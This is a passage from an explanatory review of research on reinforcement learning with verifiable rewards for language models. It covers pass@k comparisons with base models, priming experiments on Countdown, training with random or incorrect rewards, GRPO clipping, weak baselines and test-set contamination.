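In Countdown, training could lengthen a model's traces without changing how it checks each attempt. Suppose a model tries expressions in a fixed order and stops when one works. If the solution is tenth on the list, an output that stops after three attempts will be wrong, while one that continues to the tenth will be right. Training then favors longer outputs. Whether this counts as a change in reasoning is partly a matter of taste. Persistence is useful in a search, but learning to persist is a much smaller change than learning a new way to reflect.

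If length depends on the reward, a different reward should be able to shorten traces, and one experiment shows that it can. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model that had already learned from written reasoning traces but had never had reinforcement learning. Their reward subtracts a penalty as an output nears the length limit. For correct answers, they multiply the penalty by the share of outputs in the group that solved the problem, so long answers to hard problems lose less. A correct output halfway into the penalty range loses half a point and earns 0.5 if every output in the group was right. If only a quarter were right, it loses an eighth of a point and earns 0.875.

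After training, the model did better on four benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, and its outputs were 30 to 50 percent shorter, so accuracy can rise without longer outputs. The comparison with R1-Zero is imperfect, because this model started with long traces and had more to cut. Whether outputs get longer over a training run is a separate question from whether they are longer for harder problems.

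### What the base model can do with many attempts

The dispute over reflection phrases is part of a wider one about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models using a measure called pass@*k*. A model gets *k* attempts at a problem and passes if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

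pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A problem that a model solves once in 50 attempts has a pass@1 of 2 percent and a pass@128 of about 92 percent. So a model can score far lower than another when each gets one attempt, but higher when each gets many. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 128 attempts | Trained model, 128 attempts |
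|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 20% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 11% | 45% | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that the curves cross in this way on every mathematics benchmark they tried, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME problems, two other trained models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. During training, accuracy on one attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

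A model given 128 attempts at a problem may reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. At least one trace was sound for 24 of the 25 such problems the base model had solved, and for 23 of 25 for the trained model. The base model's correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems, picked by hand from 2,048 attempts, included long traces that reconsidered earlier steps. Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' traces were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could have written them. They add that distillation can widen the range of traces a model can produce.

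This agrees with an explanation Kambhampati gave to Science News. He said that DeepSeek's base model was already good at guessing, and that when the right answer is among its 15 most likely guesses, training can move it to the top. DeepSeek has come partway toward this view. The *Nature* paper concludes that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it.

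There are good replies to Yue and colleagues, though the curves still cross. The most practical is that a person with a hard problem usually wants one answer. A base model that is right once in 128 tries is no use to someone who cannot tell which answer is correct, and Yue and colleagues say plainly that pass@*k* measures the limits of a model's ability, not its usefulness. Scale may also matter. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than R1-Zero, and they name further scaling as one way reinforcement learning might get past the base model.

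*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose full title claims an ability "Beyond the Base Model", is a direct rebuttal to Yue and colleagues. It uses a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, typically from easy to hard. GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that are all wrong, and a problem that the base model almost never solves will usually produce such a group. Practice on easier problems might raise the chance of solving the hard one until a correct output turns up, which training can then reinforce. If so, the limit Yue and colleagues found would come partly from the choice and order of the problems.

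The crossing curves suggest that much of the search-like behavior that looks new in a trained model was already present, but rare, in the base model. That would also explain why Liu and colleagues found reflection before training while DeepSeek saw it increase sharply during training. The increase would still matter, because a behavior that appears in one output out of a thousand is of little use.

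### Words that accompany right answers

Knowing exactly how often a model reflects would not explain why the frequency rose. If one output in ten contains "wait", and 30 percent of those outputs are correct compared with 20 percent of the others, the average reward is 0.21, counting 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Under GRPO, outputs containing "wait" then have an average advantage of about +0.22 and the others about −0.02, so training makes the word more common.

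The calculation is the same whatever causes the gap between 30 and 20 percent. "Wait" may make the model recheck a line and find a mistake. The word may tend to occur in longer outputs, which are right more often for other reasons. Or the model may have learned it from pages written by careful mathematicians, so that it appears together with their algebra. All of these produce a rising curve, and a change in the length limit can steepen it. Outsiders cannot plot even these curves for the leading commercial models, because the developers hide the full traces.

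Researchers need experiments to tell the explanations apart. For example, they can give two copies of the same base model different habits before reinforcement learning, then compare how much each copy learns from the same rewards.

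## Experiments on the habits a model needs before training

Gandhi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind after identical reinforcement learning produced very different results in two base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Each has about 3 billion parameters, and both were initially poor at Countdown. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

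### Two base models with different habits

Half of the puzzles had three numbers and half had four, with targets drawn at random. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correct format 0.1. The researchers used PPO because it was more stable than GRPO across settings. Since half the puzzles were the easier three-number kind, a model could score 30 percent without solving any with four numbers.

At around step 30, Qwen's outputs became much longer and its accuracy started to climb. It verified and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama hardly did either throughout training. The models already differed before training. When GPT-4o-mini counted the four behaviors in the base models' outputs, all four were much more common in Qwen-2.5-3B than in Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen-2.5-3B also used them more than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than twenty times its size. The larger Llama used them more than the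 smaller one but still seldom backtracked.

These counts can't show that the behaviors caused Qwen's improvement. The two companies trained their models on different text, and Qwen may have become better at arithmetic or more inclined to write at length as a result. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's habits and kept the reinforcement learning the same.

### Priming Llama

The researchers used priming, which is brief supervised fine-tuning on examples of a behavior before reinforcement learning starts. To produce the examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model from Anthropic, worked through 1,200 Countdown puzzles under instructions to use certain behaviors and avoid others. One set of examples showed only backtracking, three each combined backtracking with one other behavior (verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining), and one showed all four. For each set,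 Llama trained on 1,000 examples and then went through the same reinforcement learning as before.

| What Llama learned from before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Countdown examples with an empty reasoning trace | About 30–35% |
| Countdown examples with placeholder tokens, as long as the traces showing all four behaviors | About 30–35% |
| Countdown traces showing all four behaviors | Level with Qwen or better |
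| The same kind of traces, but only ones with wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical web text rich in the behaviors | Comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical web text with little sign of them | Limited improvement |

In the Llama model that had seen all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, while backward chaining and subgoal setting became less frequent. When Llama had learned only backtracking and either backward chaining or subgoal setting, the second behavior persisted. Apparently, training can preserve a behavior if the model doesn't have a more useful one.

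In this experiment, priming on wrong answers worked because a trace that never reaches the target still shows the model how to try an expression, notice that it fails and start another. Reinforcement learning then made this routine accurate by rewarding the outputs in which it ended in a correct answer.

Because the priming examples were all Countdown puzzles, Llama might have learned something useful only in that game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore turned to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages in which they found little backtracking or verification. They selected one set of pages that contained these behaviors and another that contained almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger model from the Qwen family, rewrote every page as a question, a train of thought and an answer, producing 8.3 million tokens for each set. Llama continued its pretraining on one set or the other before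 the usual reinforcement learning on Countdown. Only the version trained on the behavior-rich set caught up with the smaller Qwen model.

### What the controls rule out

The examples filled with placeholder tokens control for length. Llama learned from them to write outputs as long as those in the four-behavior set but gained almost nothing, so learning to write long outputs does not alone explain the gap. Because placeholder tokens contain no calculations, this control does not show whether any long stretch of worked arithmetic would have helped Llama, even without backtracking. Training on correct step-by-step calculations of the same length, without backtracking, would have settled this.

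The wrong answers show that Llama did not need to see correct solutions. Seeing them may still have improved its arithmetic, because a trace can calculate every line correctly and still miss the target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, the line "30 + 4 is 34, minus 3 is 31" is correct but does not reach the target.

The web text is a better test of the arithmetic explanation because both sets contained the same amount of mathematics in the same format. The test is still imperfect, since pages where somebody checks a result probably contain more worked calculation than other pages. The researchers also told the rewriting model to make sure the behaviors appeared in the enriched set, which made that text partly artificial. Copying Qwen's style cannot be the explanation, though, because the same Qwen model rewrote both sets.

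When the researchers primed Qwen with empty reasoning traces, it stopped exploring the behaviors during reinforcement learning and its training suffered, though it could presumably still do arithmetic. This supports the causal claim that RLVR amplifies these behaviors where they help and improves a model much less if it lacks them. The evidence is weaker on which of the four behaviors are necessary, and on whether they matter as search or because they lead the model to do more calculation.

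### Priming with conversation

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown with a similar procedure. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the format, with nothing for style. To see whether the traces come to resemble a conversation, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro count four conversational behaviors in them.

| Behavior | What the judge counted | Change during training |
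|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | A question that the trace goes on to answer | Rose first and fastest |
| Perspective shift | A move to a different idea or approach | Rose until about step 160, then declined |
| Conflict of perspectives | Disagreement with or correction of an earlier line | Rose along with perspective shifts |
| Reconciliation | Conflicting views combined into one | Hardly rose |

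Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. At step 40 the model mostly listed attempts mechanically, but by step 120 it referred to itself as "we" and wrote remarks such as "Again no luck". Kim and colleagues describe this as two simulated personas emerging, one methodical and one more exploratory, and assign each a personality profile. The change can be described more plainly as the model learning to remark on failed attempts and propose new ones, which is verification and backtracking in conversational language. Verification increased more than any other cognitive behavior over the same period.

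Kim and colleagues' study also gives a reason for caution about the counts in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Kim's team gave the same counting instructions to Gemini and measured how closely its results agreed with a person's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.98 for verification and 0.92 for backtracking, but only 0.56 for subgoal setting and 0.58 for backward chaining. If GPT-4o-mini had similar trouble, the finding that training suppresses subgoal setting and backward chaining is less secure than the finding that it amplifies verification and backtracking.

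Kim and colleagues then primed models with either 500 dialogues or 500 monologues. Both sets covered the same problems and reached correct answers. In the dialogues, two to four characters with stated personalities took turns and ended with a consensus.

| Model and training step | Accuracy after dialogue priming | Accuracy after monologue priming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
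| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The dialogues clearly made learning faster, but it is doubtful whether they also raised final performance. They did according to the main text, but according to the caption to the learning curves, both versions eventually converge.

It is also unclear whether the conversational format caused the improvement. In the sample dialogue, one speaker gets to 20, another points out that the target is 32, and the group recalculates. The sample monologue for the same puzzle goes straight to the solution and confirms it. The dialogues may therefore have helped because they contained failed attempts and recoveries, as Gandhi and colleagues' examples did. Priming models with monologues that contain the same mistakes and corrections would separate the two explanations. Models primed with Countdown dialogues also learned faster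 on the unrelated task of telling true political headlines from false ones, but that experiment compared them with models that had received no priming.

Kim and colleagues also experimented on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, without training it further. They found an internal direction that was active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Adding this direction to the model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering, raised its Countdown accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. All four conversational behaviors became more frequent, as did verification and backtracking. This is some evidence that the conversational wording helps the model solve problems, although the added direction may affect much more than wording.

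### Controlling what the base model has learned

Priming changes a model's habits, but the original pretraining remains unknown. Other researchers have trained small models from scratch so that they know exactly what came from each stage of training.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used a program that generates arithmetic word problems with a chosen number of operations and a chosen setting, such as a zoo or a school. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems of the length used in pretraining, GRPO raised accuracy on a single attempt but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found with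 larger models. On longer problems, GRPO raised that share by up to 42 percent, provided the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model already knew.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of a model's pretraining text used a particular setting. One setting appeared in pretraining problems of every length, while another appeared only in the shortest, which had two operations each. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve longer problems in it. At 1 percent, the model learned to solve them, even those with 20 operations. Its solutions to harder problems also had structures less like the ones in the familiar setting, so reinforcement learning had combined the elementary steps from pretraining in new ways.

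Zhang and colleagues point to mid-training in discussing the gap between Qwen and Llama models. In this extra stage, a model reads text close to the problems it will later practice on. They cite a study in which Llama models given mid-training did about as well under reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. Training on Gandhi and colleagues' web text can be seen as a small-scale form of mid-training.

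Chess lets researchers observe single decisions. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before moving, and GRPO to reward them for solving chess puzzles. The traces contained only chess moves, so the models could not pick up English phrases. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in magnitude. More pretraining data also made the later improvement faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

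On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. These mixed effects help explain why, in the larger models, accuracy on one attempt improved while the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts barely changed.

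*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure. Its models simplified expressions in an artificial language by applying rewriting rules. Reinforcement learning first made the models apply individual rules more reliably, then led them to combine several applications into single valid steps, which they reused. This happened only if pretraining had already organized the individual rules into procedures. In another test, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO found short solutions to logic problems within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The starting model may still have had a very small chance of writing them, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions against treating success over many attempts as a perfect measure of what a base model can do.

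Reinforcement learning can also amplify a habit that has little benefit. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models pretrained on mixtures of text in several formats. After reinforcement learning, each model's outputs converged on one dominant format while its accuracy rose. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), which reviews such experiments, the dominant format need not be the one that performs best. In another study it reviews, a model pretrained on several solution strategies settled on the most accurate. The spread of a way of writing during training is therefore weak evidence that it was the best one available.

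### Whether the habits depend on the goal

Because the targets were random, Qwen could not have reached 60 percent by always stopping after the same number of attempts. The target must have influenced its answer, though not necessarily through the written checks.

Gandhi and colleagues report that late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks like "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried expressions one after another until it reached the target. Counting such phrases would show a decline in verification, even though the model still had to recognize a correct result. So at least some of the words were unnecessary once the model had learned the routine.

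The evidence that the target guided the models' choice of attempts is weaker. Backward chaining, which starts from the target, faded when Llama had all four behaviors available. In the chess models, the written trees grew wider but not deeper, and the models still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves. In both cases, training seems to have improved how the models generate and select candidates more than how they plan. That may be a sensible adaptation to Countdown, where attempts are short and take little computation, and Gandhi and colleagues expect that other tasks would favor other behaviors.

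Kim and colleagues used 8,262 problems to test whether the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 uses more effort on harder problems. Conversational behaviors were more common on problems that a judge rated as harder and on those that other models more often got wrong. But the hard problems included graduate-level science and the easy ones included simple logic, so subject varied with difficulty.

The priming experiments used 3-billion-parameter models and relied almost entirely on one game. The behaviors were more frequent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which suggests that larger base models may need less help. All these training experiments used accurate checkers, so they can't show how much the growth of a behavior depends on the reward being correct.

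## Training with random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the checker's accuracy matters by replacing the checker in an otherwise ordinary RLVR setup with worse ones, down to a random number generator. One model improved almost as much without a working checker as with one, but most others did not.

### Five rewards for one model

The model that improved was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics. It trained with GRPO for 300 steps on competition problems, generating 16 outputs for each. It was tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and solved 49.4 percent of them before training.

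| Reward | Which outputs earn the point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each output has an even chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

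A spurious reward has little, no or negative relation to correctness, but only the random reward in the table carries no information. A model's most common answer is often right, so majority voting works as an imperfect checker. The format reward trains the model to put its answer where the grader can find it, which it had previously failed to do about a fifth of the time. The incorrect reward also carries some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so an output that reaches them contains mostly sound reasoning. To earn this reward, an output must also finish and present a readable answer.

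The model's many correct answers do not explain why random rewards work. If 8 outputs in a group of 16 receive the reward, GRPO gives them an advantage of +1 and the other 8 an advantage of −1. When the model usually solves a problem, most of the outputs that training makes less likely are also correct. Rarer random rewards also raised accuracy, though at a different speed. When each output had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reward, only about 1.6 percent of groups contained one, and the model could learn only from those groups. Its accuracy still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points.

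The researchers repeated the experiment on eight more models. In two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, every reward except the random one produced clear gains. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with accurate rewards, and its accuracy stayed roughly flat with spurious ones. The Llama models mostly did not improve with spurious rewards, and some got worse.

### Python without an interpreter

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. When they asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short Python program, the output 10.816653826391969, and the answer 3√13. The model wrote the output itself, without running the program, and the number is accurate to 14 decimal places.

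Before reinforcement learning, 65 percent of the model's MATH-500 answers contained Python. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. During training, the share with Python rose to about 90 percent within 15 steps under most rewards. Under the random reward, it rose more slowly, reaching as much as 95.6 percent.

The model might use Python on problems that are easy for it, so the researchers also changed how much code it wrote. When they made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Rewarding any output that contained the word "python", correct or not, also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the others.

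The researchers then withheld the reward from outputs that contained Python. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect reward still helped as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests, so code cannot explain all of the improvement. Reduced repetition may also contribute, since a reward for avoiding repeated strings also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98 percent of its answers and was right less often when it did. Withholding the reward from code turned its accuracy losses under the format and incorrect rewards into gains of 8.9 and 5.5 points.

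Changing the numbers in familiar problems did not hurt Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance, but when the researchers retold a problem with a different story, the model stopped writing code. They infer that its pretraining data contained many solutions that used code. Whether the model writes code therefore seems to depend on how a problem is presented, as it would if writing code were a verbal habit, even though the code may help it reach the answer.

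### How clipping could favor old habits

Shao and colleagues' explanation of the random-reward gains rests on the clipping term in GRPO. For each token, let *ρ* be the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the output. If the output's advantage is *A*, the token contributes

min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A* )

to the quantity that training maximizes. The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − *ε* with 1 − *ε*, and a ratio above 1 + *ε* with 1 + *ε*. Shao and colleagues set *ε* to 0.2. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it because the model makes several updates, eight in these experiments, on each batch of outputs.

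When *A* is positive, the expression simplifies to *A* × min(*ρ*, 1.2). Raising the token's probability increases its value until the probability is 20 percent higher, and the gradient is zero after that. When *A* is negative, the expression becomes *A* × max(*ρ*, 0.8), so lowering the probability increases its value only until the probability is 20 percent lower.

Under random rewards, the advantage *A* averages zero and is independent of the output's content. If positive advantages contribute *μ* on average, negative advantages contribute −*μ*. The average push on a token's probability depends on the value of the ratio.

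| Current ratio | Push from positive advantages | Push from negative advantages | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | *μ* | 0 | Up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | *μ* | −*μ* | None |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −*μ* | Down |

Without clipping, the two pushes would always cancel, so random rewards would have no average effect. Clipping pushes back tokens whose probabilities have moved too far. It affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because a probability cannot exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.85 would need to reach 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, so clipping can only push it up. For a token at 0.02, clipping pushes the probability down as soon as it passes 0.024.

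Likely tokens can also gain more probability. Within one batch, a token at 0.80 can rise to 0.96 before the objective stops rewarding the increase, while one at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many batches, probability therefore shifts toward what the model already tended to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python, which happened to go with correct answers. The Llama models had no such habit to amplify, and OLMo2-7B-SFT had a harmful one.

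In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the average probability of the model's tokens only when clipping was on. The gain of about 21 points did not appear reliably without clipping. In 2025 they described clipping as a conjectured cause of the gain, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision they present it as the explanation.

### A contrary result on clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model on random rewards and found that it often improved with clipping off and could get worse with clipping on. They also found that clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens during training. From these settings they calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping supplies no useful learning signal.

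The training runs are better evidence for that conclusion than the calculation, which compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is large but averages zero, so the small, systematic correction can matter more over hundreds of updates.

The two sets of runs may conflict less than they seem to. When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, their results varied widely with the random seed, and some runs reached high accuracy. The groups also used different prompts, according to Chen and colleagues, and this model is very sensitive to prompts. Chen and colleagues add that Oertell and colleagues, who used a smaller learning rate, a shorter output limit and different training problems, found no consistent gain from random rewards.

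Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs, consistently fell throughout training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so concentrating probability on fewer outputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly improved when trained on a harder dataset of AIME problems.

Chen and colleagues base their explanation on the strength of the model. Suppose *n* of the 16 outputs for a problem are correct, and we subtract the group's average reward from each output's reward. Accurate rewards then give the correct outputs a total of *n*(16 − *n*)/16, which is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards give them an expected total of zero. Replacing accurate rewards with random ones therefore loses less when the model already solves most of its problems, so training should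 be steadier. This explains why strong models suffer less from random rewards, but not why they improve, because the expected push toward correct outputs is zero however strong the model is.

### Weak baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned whether the training had improved the models much. Most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they examined, which included *Spurious Rewards*, reported much lower scores for the starting models than official releases or standardized evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. They argue that better prompts and settings could have produced the reported gains without training.

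Shao and colleagues' own tests of prompts support much of this objection. In a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they reported that putting a passage of Latin placeholder text before each question, with no instructions, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4 to 68.8 percent. This gain of 19.4 points is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards and two-thirds of the gain from accurate ones. Not every random prompt helped, so luck played a part in finding this one.

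Learning to give answers in the expected format can't fully explain the gains from training, though Chandak and colleagues suspect that this is mainly what training teaches. The grader could read 84.1 percent of the answers with the placeholder text and 93.1 percent with another prompt, but accuracy with that other prompt was only 61.6 percent. Accurate rewards also raised accuracy to 78.5 percent, almost 10 points above the best prompt. The baselines therefore weaken the case that random rewards taught the model anything, but they leave a smaller gain that seems to require correct feedback.

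### Memorized test problems

The model may also have read the test problems and their solutions during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B received the first 40 percent of a MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest word for word and wrote a correct solution. Llama-3.1-8B completed the same problem wrongly. If spurious rewards prompt a model to recall memorized problems and solutions, they could raise its score without making it better at mathematics.

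If the gains came instead from Qwen's general mathematical ability, spurious rewards should also work on problems the model could not have read. The researchers generated new arithmetic problems and trained models on them with accurate and spurious rewards, including an inverted reward that gave a point for every wrong answer. Only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Shao and colleagues had already found a similar contrast between two years of the AIME competition. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models, every reward except the accurate one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

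In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of retrieval in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. As the model trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the questions and answers together rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as a sign that training strengthened a direct route from familiar questions to stored answers.

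To find that route, they ran the base model on a problem and replaced its activations at one layer with the trained model's. If the base model then answers correctly, the copied activations must carry something the answer depends on. Replacing the output of the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, recovered much of the trained model's accuracy up to layer 20, after which recovery dropped sharply. Scaling selected neurons in this region raised or lowered performance on the contaminated benchmarks. Llama showed no comparable pattern.

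These interventions are good evidence that the region matters to the gains, but they don't establish that the gains come from memorization. For the internal tests, Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also include problems it solved because it had started writing Python. The model improved only marginally on their clean comparison set, LiveMathBench, which gives some support to the memorization explanation. Yet the same LiveMathBench problems improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which Yan and colleagues think may come from better formatting and abilities the model already had.

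Contamination does not guarantee a gain. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did not help Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as they had helped its larger relative, although the smaller model may also have seen the test. They did help an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent in 100 steps before its training became unstable. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain the effect, but the Llama result is weak support for that because they report that the model's base and teacher were also contaminated.

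### Random rewards as a measuring instrument

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which is stronger evidence that contamination cannot fully explain such gains. The paper uses the effect to measure what a model already knows. Its measure, reachability, is the highest expected accuracy that a model can attain from its current state with a given kind and amount of training. Random rewards cannot teach the model which answers are right, so any improvement has to draw on what it already knows and on the prompt.

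They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Even accurate rewards barely helped checkpoints from early in pretraining. Accurate rewards did help later pretraining checkpoints, but random rewards still had little effect. Once mid-training on more task-focused text began, random rewards could also produce large gains. Checkpoints with the same initial accuracy could improve by very different amounts. Two that each solved 3.5 percent of the problems at first reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs with accurate rewards.

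In one experiment, Mao and colleagues separated the model being trained from the outputs it trained on. They used one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from just after mid-training began. They generated a fixed set of outputs from each, then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards.

| Checkpoint that wrote the outputs | Checkpoint trained on them | Accuracy before | Average change over 16 runs (points) | Best run afterward |
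|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the earlier one, whichever outputs they were trained on. Chen and colleagues explain the gains by how many of the outputs are correct, which cannot account for this difference because both checkpoints were trained on the same outputs. Some knowledge or habit already in the mid-training checkpoint must have made the same updates more useful.

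Mao and colleagues also trained a checkpoint from slightly later in mid-training on questions made of random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve the math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent accuracy on real problems. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The random questions had no solutions, so the model could not have learned to solve them. The instruction presumably led it to write as if working out a solution, and training sometimes strengthened a version of this that helped on real problems.

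Random rewards usually help less than the best runs suggest. An average gain of 4.5 points alongside a best run of 80 percent means that most runs gained little or lost accuracy. Picking the best run also requires knowing the right answers, so the selection uses information about correctness that the rewards lack. The averages are closer to Mao and colleagues' own definition of reachability, which uses expected accuracy.

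### Where accurate rewards differ

A random reward cannot teach a model to pursue correct answers. In Countdown with a target of 28, it would reward an expression equal to 46 as often as a correct one. The gains must come from things the model could already do, such as writing a Python solution, recalling a test problem or following an instruction. This agrees with the findings that base models reflect before any reinforcement learning and that priming matters so much.

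Random rewards could still make a model search more often. If a base model sometimes compares its attempts with the target and sometimes guesses, training that happened to favor the comparisons would produce more working searches, even though the reward was unrelated to the target. The gains rule out that the reward taught the model to search. The tests with changed goals and altered checks are needed to determine whether the amplified behavior is goal-directed.

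Accurate rewards might also work by making existing habits more common, but the random-reward experiments don't show that this is all they do. Shao and colleagues' records of Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest a difference. Before training, the model used Python in 325 of its 500 MATH-500 answers. After 150 steps with random rewards, it used Python in 410, and its accuracy was 65.0 percent. With accurate rewards, its use of code rose sharply and then fell to 237 answers, while accuracy reached 78.2 percent. The model had become better at solving problems in ordinary language and had moved away from the habit that random rewards amplified. Accurate rewards also still helped when the researchers withheld points from answers with code, and they worked for OLMo2-7B and on the newly generated arithmetic, where random and incorrect rewards failed.

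These findings complicate the curves of reflective words that DeepSeek and others recorded during training. A rise in "wait" or "let me check" would normally suggest that the phrases go with correct answers, but it is weaker evidence even of that if the algorithm can amplify a common habit without help from the reward. In the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend using spurious rewards as a control. Their runs tracked code and repetition, but the same method would work for backtracking and self-verification. Researchers could train one copy of a model with accurate rewards and another with random rewards, then count the phrases in both. Any rise that appeared only with accurate rewards would depend on the answers being right.

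## Learning the behaviors by imitation or by reward

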